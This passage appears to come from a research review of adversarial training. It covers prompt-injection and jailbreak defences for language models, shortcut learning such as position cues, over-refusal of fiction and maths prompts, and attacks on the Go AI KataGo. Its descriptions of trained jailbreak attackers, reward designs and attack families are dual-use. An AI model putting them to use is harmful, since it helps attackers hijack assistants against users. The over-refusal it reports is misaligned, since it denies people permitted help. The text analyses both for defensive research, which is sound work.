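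Choi and colleagues also report that relabelling and removal work better together than separately, but the evidence for this is doubtful because it seems to include a copying error. On all sixteen datasets, their E5 scores for relabelling alone match, to three decimal places, the scores that Thakur and colleagues had published for removing the false negatives flagged by GPT-4o mini.

### Hard but learnable

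Another approach is to train on a mix of very hard and easier examples. Takehi and colleagues added BM25's negatives (35%) and random ones (30%) to those they had mined with the 95% ceiling. They argue that a model that sees only near-positives may fail to learn broader distinctions between topics. Easier negatives also dilute the label errors. *Dense Text Retrieval based on Pretrained Language Models* (2022) describes SimANS, a method that samples moderately similar negatives ranked near the positives, and reports that these are more informative and less likely to be false negatives. *Embedding-based Retrieval in Facebook Search* (2020) reports that Facebook's search system also trained on semi-hard negatives.

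Moderate difficulty is only a rough substitute for what matters, which is whether the model can learn something true from the example. One way to estimate this is to subtract a stronger reference model's loss on the example from the learner's loss:

$$\text{learnability}=L_{\text{learner}}-L_{\text{reference}}$$

Suppose the learner has a loss of 4 on both a real hard negative and a false one. The reference model recognises the real negative as irrelevant and has a loss of 0.3 on it, which gives a learnability of 3.7. It considers the false negative relevant, so its loss there is also about 4 and the difference is close to zero. An easy negative has a low loss under both models and again scores near zero. Mining by loss alone can't separate the real hard negative from the false one. (A model that invents its own problems needs a similar filter, to exclude the impossible ones.)

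Qu and colleagues' cross-encoder filter applies this principle by keeping passages that the retriever ranks highly but a stronger model confidently rejects. The filter depends on the stronger model not having learned the same label errors. Thakur and colleagues tested six existing models of this kind on the false negatives that GPT-4o had found. On two of the datasets, the best model caught only 52.5% and 63.8% of the false negatives. Thakur and colleagues suspect that these models were also trained on data containing false negatives.

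What a model can learn also changes during training. In *U-MARVEL*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a model to search both text and images, and measured how often the right result appeared near the top. The model scored 60.6 when its only negatives were the correct results for other questions. Training only on the hardest negatives failed completely. Mixing the two kinds gave a score of 57.4, which rose to 61.7 when the team removed hard negatives with a similarity above 0.7.

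Starting from that 61.7 model, the team could train on hard negatives alone, using 50 per question, and the score rose to 62.2. They credit mainly the better starting point, but also the larger number of negatives, which reduced the influence of each false one. When they kept the same hard examples but replaced the yes-or-no labels with graded scores from a stronger system, the score rose to 63.2, so the extra point came from better targets. Unlike a yes-or-no label, a graded score can record that an unlabelled passage is nearly as relevant as the labelled one.

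Li, Xie and colleagues (2026) had similar problems in *Beyond Recall Saturation* when training rerankers, which reorder a retriever's results, for Chinese legal search. In early trials, using only the hardest negatives made training unstable. They settled on about 50% hard, 30% medium and 20% easy negatives, all from the retriever's top 300 results. They then trained a 0.6-billion-parameter reranker in two stages, first on negatives that the retriever ranked highly, then on negatives that the reranker itself ranked highly after the first stage.

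On CSAID, one of two public benchmarks, the score based on the first relevant result rose from 66.4 to 81.6. On the other, STARD, it fell from 57.8 to 53.1, and the share of relevant passages ranked in the top 30 fell from 78.8% to 56.3%. These drops occurred even though the training data included questions from STARD's training set. Both STARD figures fell further when new negatives were mined more often as the reranker changed.

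The reranker lost many relevant passages while its first relevant result moved only a little, as one would expect if it had learned to accept one good passage and reject others like it. However, the team did not check for false negatives, and suggests that the reranker may have become too specialised to its training data. A 4-billion-parameter reranker trained with the same two stages improved on both benchmarks and placed 88.2% of STARD's relevant passages in the top 30, the same share as before training.

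## Do language models trained against attacks learn to recognise harm or surface cues?

Attacks on language models take two main forms. In a *prompt injection*, a third party plants an instruction in material that the model reads for an honest user, such as an email or a web page. The instruction may be harmless in itself, so to resist the attack the model has to work out who wrote it. In a *jailbreak*, the user is the attacker and words a harmful request so that the model answers it instead of refusing. To resist this, the model has to work out what its answer would help somebody do.

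*Defence fine-tuning* trains a finished model further on simulated attacks, paired with the replies it should have given. *Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) describes SecAlign, a leading defence against prompt injection. SecAlign takes an ordinary instruction and its data, such as a request for a recipe and the name of a dish, and inserts an unrelated instruction into the data, such as a question about yoga. Training then makes the good reply, which gives the recipe, more likely relative to the bad reply, which answers the yoga question. The untrusted data also sits in its own marked slot, so the model could learn exactly the right rule, which is to ignore instructions inside the slot and follow those outside it. StruQ, an earlier method, also uses a slot but trains only on good replies.

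But the simulated attacks also share a position. SecAlign always put the inserted instruction at the end of the data, much as AddSent always put its distracting sentence at the end of the paragraph.

### Position, trigger words and topic

*Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether Llama 3 and Mistral models trained with StruQ or SecAlign relied on three surface cues. Every test prompt was harmless, so the models had no good reason to refuse any.

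To test position, they put two unrelated exam questions in one prompt and asked for answers to both. The table shows how often the models gave no recognisable answer to questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test:

| Model | Defence | First question | Second question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | None | 0.5% | 4.0% |
| Llama 3 | StruQ | 6.0% | 90.0% |
| Llama 3 | SecAlign | 3.5% | 34.0% |
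| Mistral | None | 2.7% | 2.3% |
| Mistral | StruQ | 2.4% | 62.2% |
| Mistral | SecAlign | 1.1% | 89.6% |

The Llama figures probably overstate the problem. Li and colleagues put the second question in the slot for untrusted data, where the defences had trained the model not to follow instructions, so ignoring it was arguably correct. The Mistral prompts had no such slot, yet the SecAlign model still went from 1.1% on the first question to 89.6% on the second. It's hard to see what could explain that except position. When the prompt contained five questions, the Mistral model trained with StruQ began skipping them from the second one onwards, while the original kept answering. (Not all of these failures are refusals in the usual sense, because the count includes empty replies and any reply without an identifiable answer.)

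Li and colleagues' evidence on *trigger words* is weaker than their headline figure of a 50% increase in false refusals suggests. They asked models whether prompts were attacks, comparing ordinary harmless prompts with 113 harmless prompts that each contained three words common in attacks, such as "override". The largest rise in false alarms, from 9.1% to 58.5%, came from LakeraGuard, a separate filter that screens prompts before they reach a language model. False alarms from the two fine-tuned Llama models rose from below 1% to 12% and 16%, but those from the undefended Llama also rose, from 2% to 7%. Mistral trained with SecAlign flagged none of the 113 prompts.

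The two sets of prompts also differed in ways other than the trigger words. When the team deleted those words, LakeraGuard's false alarms fell only to 47.7%, so the words account for about 11 percentage points. Deleting them had the largest effect on another filter, ProtectAIv2, whose false alarms fell from 53.9% to 23.8%. Li and colleagues report that inserting neutral technical words as a control did not raise refusals. So some filters react to single words, but the fine-tuned models do so much less.

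The *topic* test is weaker still. Average accuracy on three exam benchmarks, whose subjects were absent from the defence data, fell from 23.3% to 10.1% for Mistral with SecAlign. But Li and colleagues didn't compare this with accuracy on familiar topics. For three of the four defended models, the averages are also within a tenth of a point of those from the two-question test, so the drop may mostly reflect the same position effect.

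### Random placement

Chen and colleagues found the same position shortcut in a far larger model, Llama 3.3 70B. They tested it on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an assistant uses software tools to carry out office and banking tasks. After training with injections always at the end, the model often returned nothing. It had learned to ignore the last instruction in its input, which was now the user's request, because developers usually place their standing instructions before it.

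To fix this, they put the simulated injection at the beginning of the data in 45% of training examples and at the end in another 45%. In the remaining 10%, the injection imitates a finished reply followed by a new request, so it has to come at the end.

| | Original model | Injections always last | Random placement |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo tasks completed, no attack | 59.8% | 15.5% | 84.5% |
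| Web-browsing tasks completed, no attack | 62.2% | 48.6% | 59.5% |
| Successful attacks, AgentDojo | 14.7% | 0% | 1.9% |
| Successful attacks, text tasks | 99.7% | 4.0% | 4.0% |

The 0% in the middle column is weak evidence of robustness, because a model that does nothing can't follow an injected instruction. The broken model would have ranked first on AgentDojo's security score alone.

It's less clear why the model with random placement completed more tasks than the original. In the logs, the original often failed to produce a usable tool call or got stuck in a loop, but Chen and colleagues couldn't establish the cause. The gain seems peculiar to this model, since completion rates for three others fell by one or two points after the same training. Random placement also wasn't enough by itself. The figures above come from training on replies written by the original model. With replies from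 a much older model, AgentDojo completion was only 15.5%, even with random placement.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether training on two positions had taught the model only to skip the first and last sentences. They blended several instructions into the text of news articles. The original model followed them in 52.9% of articles and the defended model in none. To test whether the defended model ignored anything that sounds like a command, they asked for paraphrases of sentences that gave orders. It paraphrased 78.9% correctly, compared with 19.8% for the original, which tended to carry out the orders. The defended model had therefore learned more than these two shortcuts.

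### Better targets for simple attacks

Random placement did not protect a model against attackers who adapt to it. In *SecOPD*, Peng, Lian and colleagues (2026) trained a new attacker against each version of another model, Qwen3.6-27B. With ten attempts per task, the attacker succeeded on 97.9% of tasks against the original and 94.0% against the version trained with Meta-SecAlign. A simpler adaptive attack, which imitated the markers between messages, succeeded on only 5.5% of tasks against the Meta-SecAlign version.

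A lack of variety in the training attacks can't be the whole reason for the 94.0%. Peng and colleagues also kept the training attacks simple but changed what the model learned from them, and a newly trained attacker succeeded on only 9.0% of tasks against the resulting model. During training, the model replies to an input that contains an injection. A frozen copy of the original model then reads the same input without the injection and scores each token (a word or part of a word) in that reply. Training encourages tokens to which the copy assigns a higher probability than the model does, and discourages the others. If a reply answers the user and then obeys the injection, training discourages only the second part, whereas SecAlign compares only whole replies. The trained model's average score on seven benchmarks was 88.1%, the same as the original's.

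Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *SecPO*, changed both the attacks and the training target. SecAlign's loss on one example is −log σ(m), where σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and

$$m=\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_0(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_l\mid x)}\right]$$

Here x is the input with the injection, y_w is the good reply, y_l is the bad one, π_θ is the model in training, π₀ is the original model and β is a constant, set to 0.1. The loss rewards improvement over the original, which is easy to achieve because the original usually follows injected instructions. SecPO removes the injection from x in the second term only. The model then has to favour the good reply as strongly as the original does when the input has no injection.

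Suppose the original model assigns the bad reply a log-probability 50 units higher than the good reply under attack, and 150 units lower without the attack. When the model being trained assigns the two replies equal probability, m is 0.1 × 50 = 5 under the old loss. Since σ(5) is 0.993, training on that example nearly stops. Under the new loss, m is 0.1 × (−150) = −15, so training continues at almost full strength.

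To produce the attacks, a second language model revised each injection over 240 attempts, using a judge's feedback. The team then tested Llama 3.1 8B against three attack methods absent from training. These attacks succeeded on 85% to 95% of tasks against a version trained with Meta-SecAlign, but on 7% to 12% against the SecPO version. Stronger training attacks reduced the attacks' success rates by a factor of 1.5 to 14.5, depending on the attack, and the new loss reduced them by a further factor of 2.4 to 4.6.

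These methods still insert instructions from unrelated examples, so a model could learn to ignore whatever is off topic. The SecPO experiments help check this because they include 481 agent tasks in which the injection concerned the same subject as the user's request. In one, the user asked for a medical diagnosis and the injection asked for a wrong one. Attacks on Qwen3.6-27B trained with SecPO succeeded on 12.3% of these tasks, compared with 7.6% across the whole benchmark. The model may rely on topic, but evidently only a little.

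### An attacker without templates

In a jailbreak, the whole prompt comes from the user, so no separate field can mark the part to distrust. The defender has to judge the request itself, and the attacker's habits matter more than they would if the untrusted text were marked.

Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *CHASE*, suspected that defences generalise poorly because they train on a narrow range of attacks. They trained an attacker without showing it any existing jailbreaks. Its only instructions were to rewrite a harmful request while preserving its intent. For each request it wrote eight versions, the target model (Llama 3.1 8B) replied to them, and reinforcement learning favoured the versions that earned the highest reward:

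$$R=(1-r)\,\frac{s+c}{2}\times I$$

The value of r is 1 if the target refuses and 0 if it doesn't. The scores s and c, each from 0 to 1, measure how specific and how convincing the reply is. The score I, also from 0 to 1, is a judge model's estimate of how fully the reply serves the original request.

Multiplying the reply and intent scores stops the attacker from earning a high reward by asking for something harmless. Suppose one rewrite gets a perfect reply to a question barely related to the original request, scoring 1 for the reply and 0.1 for intent. Another gets a mediocre reply to the original request, scoring 0.5 on both. Averaging the scores would rank the first rewrite higher (0.55 to 0.5), but multiplying them ranks the second higher (0.25 to 0.1).

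Markasserithodi and colleagues then trained a defender, starting from the same Llama model, on about 800 plainly harmful requests and 800 successful rewrites. They began with reinforcement learning, which learns from differences between several replies to the same prompt. Llama nearly always refused the plain requests and nearly always answered the rewrites, so there were few differences to learn from, and after this stage the defender refused only 48% of the rewrites. In the second stage, they sampled many replies to each rewrite and kept the best refusal. They then fine-tuned the defender on equal parts of these refusals, refusals of plain requests, and helpful answers to ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset.

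They tested it on 200 harmful requests with five families of attack. PAIR rewrites a prompt repeatedly in response to the target's replies, TAP searches a branching tree of rewrites, AutoDAN evolves prompts with a genetic algorithm, PAP uses persuasion, and the fifth translates requests into languages with little training data. As a comparison, they put stored PAIR attacks through the same training procedure. These are the average harmfulness scores, from 0 to 1:

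| Attack | Original model | Trained on stored PAIR attacks | Trained on CHASE attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 0.67 | 0.14 | 0.51 |
| TAP | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.27 |
| AutoDAN | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.22 |
| PAP | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.27 |
| Translation | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Average | 0.479 | 0.342 | 0.272 |

Training on CHASE attacks reduced the average attack success rate across five attack families by 43.2%, compared with 28.6% for training on PAIR attacks. This comparison understates CHASE's advantage because PAIR was one of the five families tested, so only the PAIR-trained defender had trained on any of them. Excluding PAIR, the reductions are 51% and 9%. Training on PAIR mostly improved resistance to PAIR, while training on the rewrites that the CHASE attacker discovered for itself produced resistance that carried over to three other families. PAIR, which adapts to refusals, remained fairly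 effective against the CHASE-trained defender, and a collection of hand-written role-play attacks succeeded 27.8% of the time.

Varied attacks may matter less for other kinds of defence. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) presents a method that selects and rescales some of a model's attention heads, which pass information between words. The method rejected 96.4% of attacks when trained on plain harmful requests without attacks, and 96.6% when the training data also included two families of jailbreaks. Over-refusal was about 10% in both cases.

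### Is refusing fiction a shortcut?

The CHASE defender refused none of 100 ordinary requests, but those came from Alpaca, which had also supplied its harmless training examples. It complied with only 44.4% of the prompts in XSTest, a set of 250 harmless prompts that look dangerous. It answered 96% of the questions about the privacy of public figures and 76% of those asking for definitions, but only 8% of the prompts that were safe because they concerned a game or a story. Its average score on MT-Bench, a test of general answer quality marked out of 10, fell from 7.42 to 5.50, with most of the loss in mathematics, science and the humanities.

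Markasserithodi and colleagues defend this pattern as a targeted heuristic. They cite a survey in which 98% of jailbreaks found in the wild relied on pretence, usually role play. Their attacker discovered the same framings without examples, and the defender learned to refuse them. They also quote XSTest, which suggests that refusing some requests set in fiction may be worthwhile if it eliminates simple jailbreaks.

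Refusing all pretence is a defensible policy, since an operator may accept many needless refusals if a successful attack does enough damage. But the 98% figure supports this policy less than it seems to, because it is the share of jailbreaks that involve pretence and doesn't show how many requests involving pretence are harmless. Suppose one request in 1,000 is a jailbreak and 5% of harmless requests involve fiction or role play. Refusing all pretence would then block about 51 harmless requests for every jailbreak stopped.

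The rule also fits the definition of a shortcut, since it works on the training attacks and fails when the same framing has a harmless purpose. Markasserithodi and colleagues acknowledge in their limitations that the defender classifies by framing rather than by the user's intent. Fictional framing doesn't explain all the refusals, though. The defender answered only 24% of safe prompts with figurative language and 44% of those that used a dangerous word in an innocent sense, and neither type needs a fictional setting. It probably reacts to alarming vocabulary as well. Its refusals still tracked harm to some extent, because it refused 99% of the matching unsafe prompts and resisted unfamiliar attacks. It seems to have learned to refuse most harmful requests along with many harmless ones that resemble them.

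### The harmless part of a harmful request

Safety training can produce this kind of over-refusal even without jailbreaks. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* that most words in a harmful request are usually innocent. For example, someone who wants help making a fake testimonial video is also asking for help and mentioning making a video, which are both harmless. A model that learns to refuse this request can also learn to refuse harmless requests with the same wording.

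One study took a version of Llama 3 8B that rarely refused anything and fine-tuned it on harmful requests paired with refusals and harmless Alpaca requests paired with answers. It then tested the model on copies of the harmful training requests, which GPT-4o had rewritten to remove the harmful intent and keep the rest. The model refused 71% of these copies, compared with 4% before fine-tuning. The refusal rate fell to 45% as the copies were reworded to be less like the originals. None of the copies was harmful, so the refusals depended partly on resemblance to the training text.

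The remedy was to train on the cleaned-up requests with helpful answers. There were only 248 of these, and Xue and colleagues used them in place of about 22,000 Alpaca examples:

| Refusals or attack success after training | With 22,000 Alpaca examples | With 248 matched examples |
|---|---|---|
| School maths problems refused | 96% | 1% |
| Database queries refused | 99% | 5% |
| Harmless JailbreakBench prompts refused | 96% | 56% |
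| Harmful SorryBench requests answered | 1.4% | 8.0% |

A model that refuses 96% of school maths problems is an extreme case, and the team measured refusals crudely, by looking for stock phrases. Even so, a few harmless examples that resembled the harmful ones did far more good than thousands that didn't, though they left the defence slightly weaker. Matching doesn't solve the whole problem, because the 56% refusal rate compares with only 10% on the same prompts before training. An obvious experiment for CHASE would be to replace some of the Alpaca examples with harmless stories and games.

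### Coverage error and local attack error

A narrow set of training prompts also causes the opposite error, where a model answers a harmful request because the training set didn't include that wording. This is *coverage error*. For example, a model may refuse a request but answer it when it is put in the past tense or in another language. Hu and colleagues argue that researchers have neglected coverage error, and they distinguish it from *local attack error*, where the training set includes a prompt but training misses the worst change to it.

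Their method, Distributional Adversarial Training, addresses both. It uses a diffusion language model, which can write a prompt to fit a given reply as well as a reply to fit a given prompt. For each of 100 harmful behaviours, Hu and colleagues fixed the start of a harmful reply, had the diffusion model write 1,000 prompts that might lead to it, and kept the 16 that worked best on the target model. To reduce local attack error, they then perturbed the numerical vectors representing each prompt and trained the target model to refuse anyway. A penalty kept its replies to ordinary prompts close to those of the original model.

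They support the approach with a bound on the gap between two average losses under attack:

$$|R_{\text{pop}}-R_{\text{diff}}|\le 2M\varepsilon$$

R_pop is the average loss over prompts as they occur in natural language, R_diff is the average loss over prompts from the diffusion model, and M is the largest absolute value the loss can take. The *fidelity assumption* is that, averaged over harmful replies, the diffusion model's distribution of prompts is within ε of the true one in *total variation*, the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions assign to the same set of prompts. Moving a fraction ε of the probability from prompts with loss −M to prompts with loss M changes the average by 2Mε, so R_pop and R_diff differ by at most that much. With M at 1 and ε at 0.1, they differ by at most 0.2. With M at 1 and ε at 1, the bound is 2, which any two losses between −1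 and 1 already satisfy.

The theorem is sound, but we can infer little from it about the actual training run. Nobody knows ε for natural language, and the theorem requires a finite M, while the method's loss uses log-probabilities, which can fall without limit. Hu and colleagues also trained on the 16 most effective prompts out of every 1,000, a very different distribution from the one in the theorem. This selection improved robustness. At equal compliance with harmless requests, a model trained on the best 16 prompts resisted 78% of diffusion-written attacks, compared with 39% for one trained on the worst 16. Better coverage also helped, as raising the number of prompts per behaviour from 1 to 16 cut the success rate of these attacks from 54% to 22%.

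With Llama 3 8B, the combined method left the model open to at least one of five attacks on 36% of harmful requests, compared with 88% for either part alone. Most of the gain over perturbations alone came from diffusion-written attacks, which now succeeded on 32% of requests. These attacks use the same technique as the training data, so this is close to testing on the same generator. The other four attacks succeeded about as often as with perturbations alone. Qwen2.5-14B gives better evidence of gains beyond that technique, because success rates also fell for three attacks that don't use a diffusion model. The share of requests open to any attack fell from 93% with perturbations alone to 18%. Compliance on XSTest dropped from 66% to 46% for Llama and from 75% to 46% for Qwen.

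### Recovering after an unsafe start

Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2026), in *Adversarial Self-Distillation*, examined what the Qwen model had learned from this training. They sampled 100,000 replies to harmful requests, and 99.66% were the same one-sentence apology. Before training, the most common reply had made up 0.03%. Refusals worded differently had become far less likely than before training. The model had learned to produce one particular refusal, which is narrower than learning to refuse in general.

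Researchers tested a model trained on a fixed refusal by writing the first few tokens of a compliant answer for it and letting it continue. Within eight tokens its refusals had disappeared. It sometimes went on to comply, but more often it stopped or fell into a meaningless loop. Training on a fixed refusal teaches a model how to continue that refusal once it has begun, but gives it no direct guidance on what to do halfway through a harmful answer.

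Their alternative resembles Peng and colleagues' method for prompt injection. The model replies to an attacked request, and a frozen copy that sees only the original request scores the reply token by token. When the reply is harmful, the model learns how the copy would continue from each point in it. Akhondzadeh and colleagues show that, after any opening w, the probabilities that the model and the copy will eventually refuse differ by at most

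$$\sqrt{K(w)/2}$$

where K(w) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the model's distribution of continuations is from the copy's. If the copy recovers 90% of the time and K(w) is 0.02, the model recovers at least 80% of the time. The bound is useless if the copy itself doesn't recover, and the actual training only approximates K(w). In the experiment, though, the new model did keep refusing after compliant openings more often than the earlier one, at every length tested.

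At least one of the tested attacks succeeded on 14% of requests against this Qwen model, and on 44% against the version trained with Distributional Adversarial Training. Hu and colleagues had reported 18% for that version. Their figure was lower mainly because their PAIR attack never succeeded, while Akhondzadeh and colleagues' PAIR attack succeeded on 35% of requests. The comparison favours the new method because its training included every kind of attack in the test except repeated sampling of the plain request, although the harmful requests used in training were different.

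Recovery did not improve the models' judgement of which requests are harmful. Qwen's compliance on XSTest fell to 31%, compared with 50% after Distributional Adversarial Training and 84% for the original model. It refused 68% of prompts in which a dangerous word had an innocent meaning, up from 8% originally. When asked how to terminate a Python process, it called the request inappropriate and then gave the commands. Half of Llama's harmless training prompts resembled harmful requests, and its compliance was 44%, about the same as after Distributional Adversarial Training. In a separate one-round run with no harmless training prompts, Llama refused every XSTest prompt.

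## Does repeating attack and defence close the gaps?

Most of the language-model defences described so far were trained against attacks generated beforehand. CHASE, for example, trained one attacker against a fixed model, then one defender on that attacker's prompts. Peng and colleagues trained a new attacker against an existing defence, and the attacker succeeded on 94% of tasks. An obvious response is to train the defender against the new attacker too, and to repeat the process until new attackers find no attacks that work.

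Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tried repeating attack and defence in the board game Go, which is about as favourable a setting for defence as possible. The rules are exact, the best programs play far better than any person, and an attacker can only place a stone or pass. Learning to resist attacks also shouldn't make a program worse at ordinary play, because an attack is itself a game of Go.

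### Self-play and the cyclic attack

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, and a player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. KataGo, then the strongest open-source Go program, learned by playing against itself (*self-play*). For any position, its neural network outputs a probability for each possible move and an estimate of the chance of winning. A search uses these numbers to look ahead. Training pulls the network's move probabilities towards the moves the search favoured, and its estimate of winning towards the game's actual result. Researchers measure the amount of search in *visits*, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move.

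Self-play resembles adversarial training in which the learner is its own generator. Whenever the program finds a way to beat itself, it can learn to counter it. Idealised versions of self-play provably reach a Nash equilibrium, a strategy that no opponent can exploit. One might therefore expect a superhuman program trained this way to have few weaknesses left.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, found a large gap in KataGo's play. They trained a small network to play against a frozen copy of KataGo, learning only from its own moves. In its search, the attacker used KataGo's network, rather than its own, to predict KataGo's moves. It trained first against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it began to win.

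The first attacker learned to get KataGo to pass too early when KataGo played without search. Wang and colleagues blocked this with a fixed rule and trained a second attacker, which found what they call the *cyclic attack*. The attacker builds a small group of stones, lets KataGo surround it with a ring of stones, and then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo treats the ring as safe until the attacker is one move from capturing all of it. This attacker won 97% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits, and 72% when it used 10 million.

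An amateur can easily defend against the attack by capturing the small group inside the ring first. That group has few empty points around it, and capturing it gives the ring room to survive. The attacker otherwise plays terribly and loses to most amateurs, even though it beats KataGo, which beats professionals.

KataGo's developer, David Wu, has suggested that the network learned a local rule for judging whether a group is safe, and that the rule fails on large rings. If so, the weakness is a shortcut as well as a blind spot, because the rule worked on the positions that self-play produced, which rarely included those where it fails.

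### Three defences

The first defence Tseng and colleagues tested was Wu's own. From December 2022, KataGo started 0.08% of its self-play games from hand-written positions based on the cyclic attack, and the share later grew to a few tenths of a percent. KataGo therefore played out these positions against itself, without needing an attacker.

For the second, the team alternated attack and defence for nine rounds. In each round, the defender played 18% of its training games against a frozen copy of the latest attacker and the rest against itself to preserve its general skill. The team then trained the attacker against the improved defender.

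The third defence changed the architecture. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which processes the board in small neighbourhoods and might therefore favour local rules. Tseng and colleagues trained a new program from scratch using a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. They estimate that it plays at the level of the best humans with 32,768 visits, and it won two of three games against professionals.

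The table shows how well these defenders performed. The last column compares total training computation, including the computation used to train any earlier network that the attacker or defender started from.

| Defender | Attacker | Defender's visits | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's compute, relative to defender's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original KataGo, 2022 | First cyclic attacker | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
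| Seeded KataGo, December 2023 | Retrained cyclic attacker | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| Seeded KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" attacker | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Seeded KataGo, May 2024 | Another cyclic attacker | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine-round defender | Last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Nine-round defender | New attacker | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Nine-round defender | Same new attacker | 4,096 | 4% | 5% |
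| Transformer | Adapted cyclic attacker | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The seeded positions stopped the attack they came from, and Wu's later additions did the same. The "gift" attacker used a trick that didn't involve a ring. It induced KataGo to give away two stones to set up the recapture of one, which a rule against repeating an earlier position forbade. In February 2024 Wu added positions from this attacker and from the retrained cyclic one. By May, the gift attacker's win rate had fallen from 91% to 0% and the cyclic attacker's from 65% to 3%. Tseng and colleagues then used 293 GPU-days (days of work for one graphics chip) to adapt an older attacker. It learned to build a larger, oblong ring and won 75% of games at 4,096 visits.

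### What nine rounds achieved

Each defender in the nine-round series quickly learned to beat the attacker it trained against, winning more than 95% of games at 256 visits. With moderate search, it also kept beating all earlier attackers, because its training data still included games from every previous round.

The last attacker in the series, which no defender had trained against, still won 42% of games at 65,536 visits. Tseng and colleagues also trained a new attacker without using any of the intermediate attackers or defenders. They started from an early version of Wang and colleagues' attacker that had not yet learned to use rings. The new attacker still learned a ring attack, using less than 5% of the defender's training compute, and won 81% of games at 512 visits.

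That percentage makes it look as if the attack took slightly less compute than it did, because most of the defender's compute went into KataGo's original training. The nine rounds added about 4,400 GPU-days, including training the attackers. The new attacker took about 1,400, roughly a third as much.

The nine rounds made it harder to find an attack that survives deep search. The new attacker's win rate dropped to 4% at 4,096 visits, and a second new attacker's fell from 91% at 512 visits to 5% at 4,096, whereas the first cyclic attacker had quickly progressed to beating the original KataGo at high search. But the rounds didn't remove such attacks. The last attacker in the series still works against deep search, and it trained only against defenders using up to 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues can't predict whether more training would have brought the new attackers to the first cyclic attacker's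 level, because that attacker had made little progress for hundreds of GPU-days before it suddenly improved.

The defence also weakened the program's ordinary play. With both programs using 4,096 visits, the final defender lost 66% of its games against the original KataGo. The training recipe, which the team simplified in several ways, may have caused this, since nothing in the rules of Go requires a trade-off between robustness and ordinary skill.

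All nine attackers used rings. They varied the size and position of the ring and the stones inside it, but a person who can stop one can stop them all. The defenders apparently learned to stop particular kinds of ring without learning to stop rings in general. Over the nine rounds, the defenders used 282 GPU-days and the attackers 5,114, about 18 times as much. Because learning each defence took so little compute, Tseng and colleagues think that faster ways of finding varied attacks might eventually make the approach work.

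### Did self-play cause the blind spot?

The transformer result counts against the idea that convolutional networks are to blame. The adapted attacker beat the transformer in 78% of games, and even the original attacker, which had never played it, won 2.5% at 512 visits. That rate is low but surprising for an attacker that can't beat amateurs. (The 467% in the table is so high because the transformer had little training. Adapting the attacker took less compute than training the transformer.) Tseng and colleagues also mention ResTNet, a 2024 network that combines the two architectures. It was more robust than a similar convolutional network on a set of cyclic positions, but still vulnerable.

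They mostly rule out architecture and suggest self-play as a likely cause. A program that always plays a copy of itself faces an opponent that misjudges the same positions. If both copies evaluate rings as safe, neither will attack one, and the error never leads to a loss.

This explains well how the blind spot could arise, but not why it persisted. The seeded and nine-round defenders trained on many games in which rings mattered, and they still failed on slightly different rings. Either the added games were too few or too similar, or the general rule is hard for these networks to learn from examples. Tseng and colleagues do not rule out that the problem lies in deep learning more generally. A direct test would be to train a similar network with a different method. Tseng and colleagues suggest training against a population of different opponents, or using the equilibrium-seeking method that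 produced a strong program for the board game Stratego.

### Why a successful attacker repeats itself

The Go attackers kept finding variations on one idea, and attackers made from language models tend to do the same. The reason lies partly in how they learn. A common method is group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. For each harmful request, the attacker writes a group of attempts and a judge scores the defender's reply to each. In the simplest version, attempt i gets a reward rᵢ of 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails, and training weights it by

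$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma_r}$$

where r̄ is the group's average reward and σᵣ is its standard deviation. If 4 of 16 attempts succeed, each success has a weight of +1.73 and each failure −0.58. Training makes the successes more likely and the failures less likely. Nothing in the formula depends on whether the four successes used four methods or one.

A small advantage can then compound. Suppose an attacker starts out using two methods equally often, one that works 60% of the time and one that works 50%, and each update multiplies a method's share of the attacks by its success rate, then rescales the shares to add up to 100%. After 10 updates the better method makes up 86% of the attacks, and after 20 it makes up 97%. The other method still works half the time, but the attacker has almost stopped using it.

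Training the defender at the same time may not correct this. As the defender learns to resist the attacker's usual method, the other becomes more effective, but by then the attacker may try it only once in 40 attempts and so has few chances to learn that it works. The defender meanwhile trains almost entirely against the usual method, and its resistance to the other can stay weak, which a more varied set of attacks would have prevented.

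### Loss of diversity in co-training

Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) observed this narrowing in *Learning to Attack and Defend*. They first trained an attacker against a fixed model, then alternated between updating the attacker and a defender, ten steps at a time. Without the attacker's head start, the defender dominated, because resisting a weak attacker is easier than discovering a new attack. They also rewarded the defender for answering harmless requests helpfully.

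The defender, Qwen2.5-7B, improved on most tests. When it trained against a 14-billion-parameter attacker, the attack success rate fell from 18.8% to 4.7% on HarmBench and from 23.7% to 1.7% on WildGuardTest. It answered 93.6% of the harmless requests that sound alarming in XSTest, down from 95.6%. The improvement was proportionally smaller on DAN, a collection of hand-written jailbreaks, where the rate fell from 39.3% to 24.0%.

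During training, the attacker settled on a narrow set of ways to frame its requests, and Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that this is why the defender struggled with DAN. They tried two ways to keep the attacker's choice of individual words more random. One increased diversity slightly but was hard to tune. The other kept the randomness of the wording stable, but the attacker's dominant strategy didn't change.

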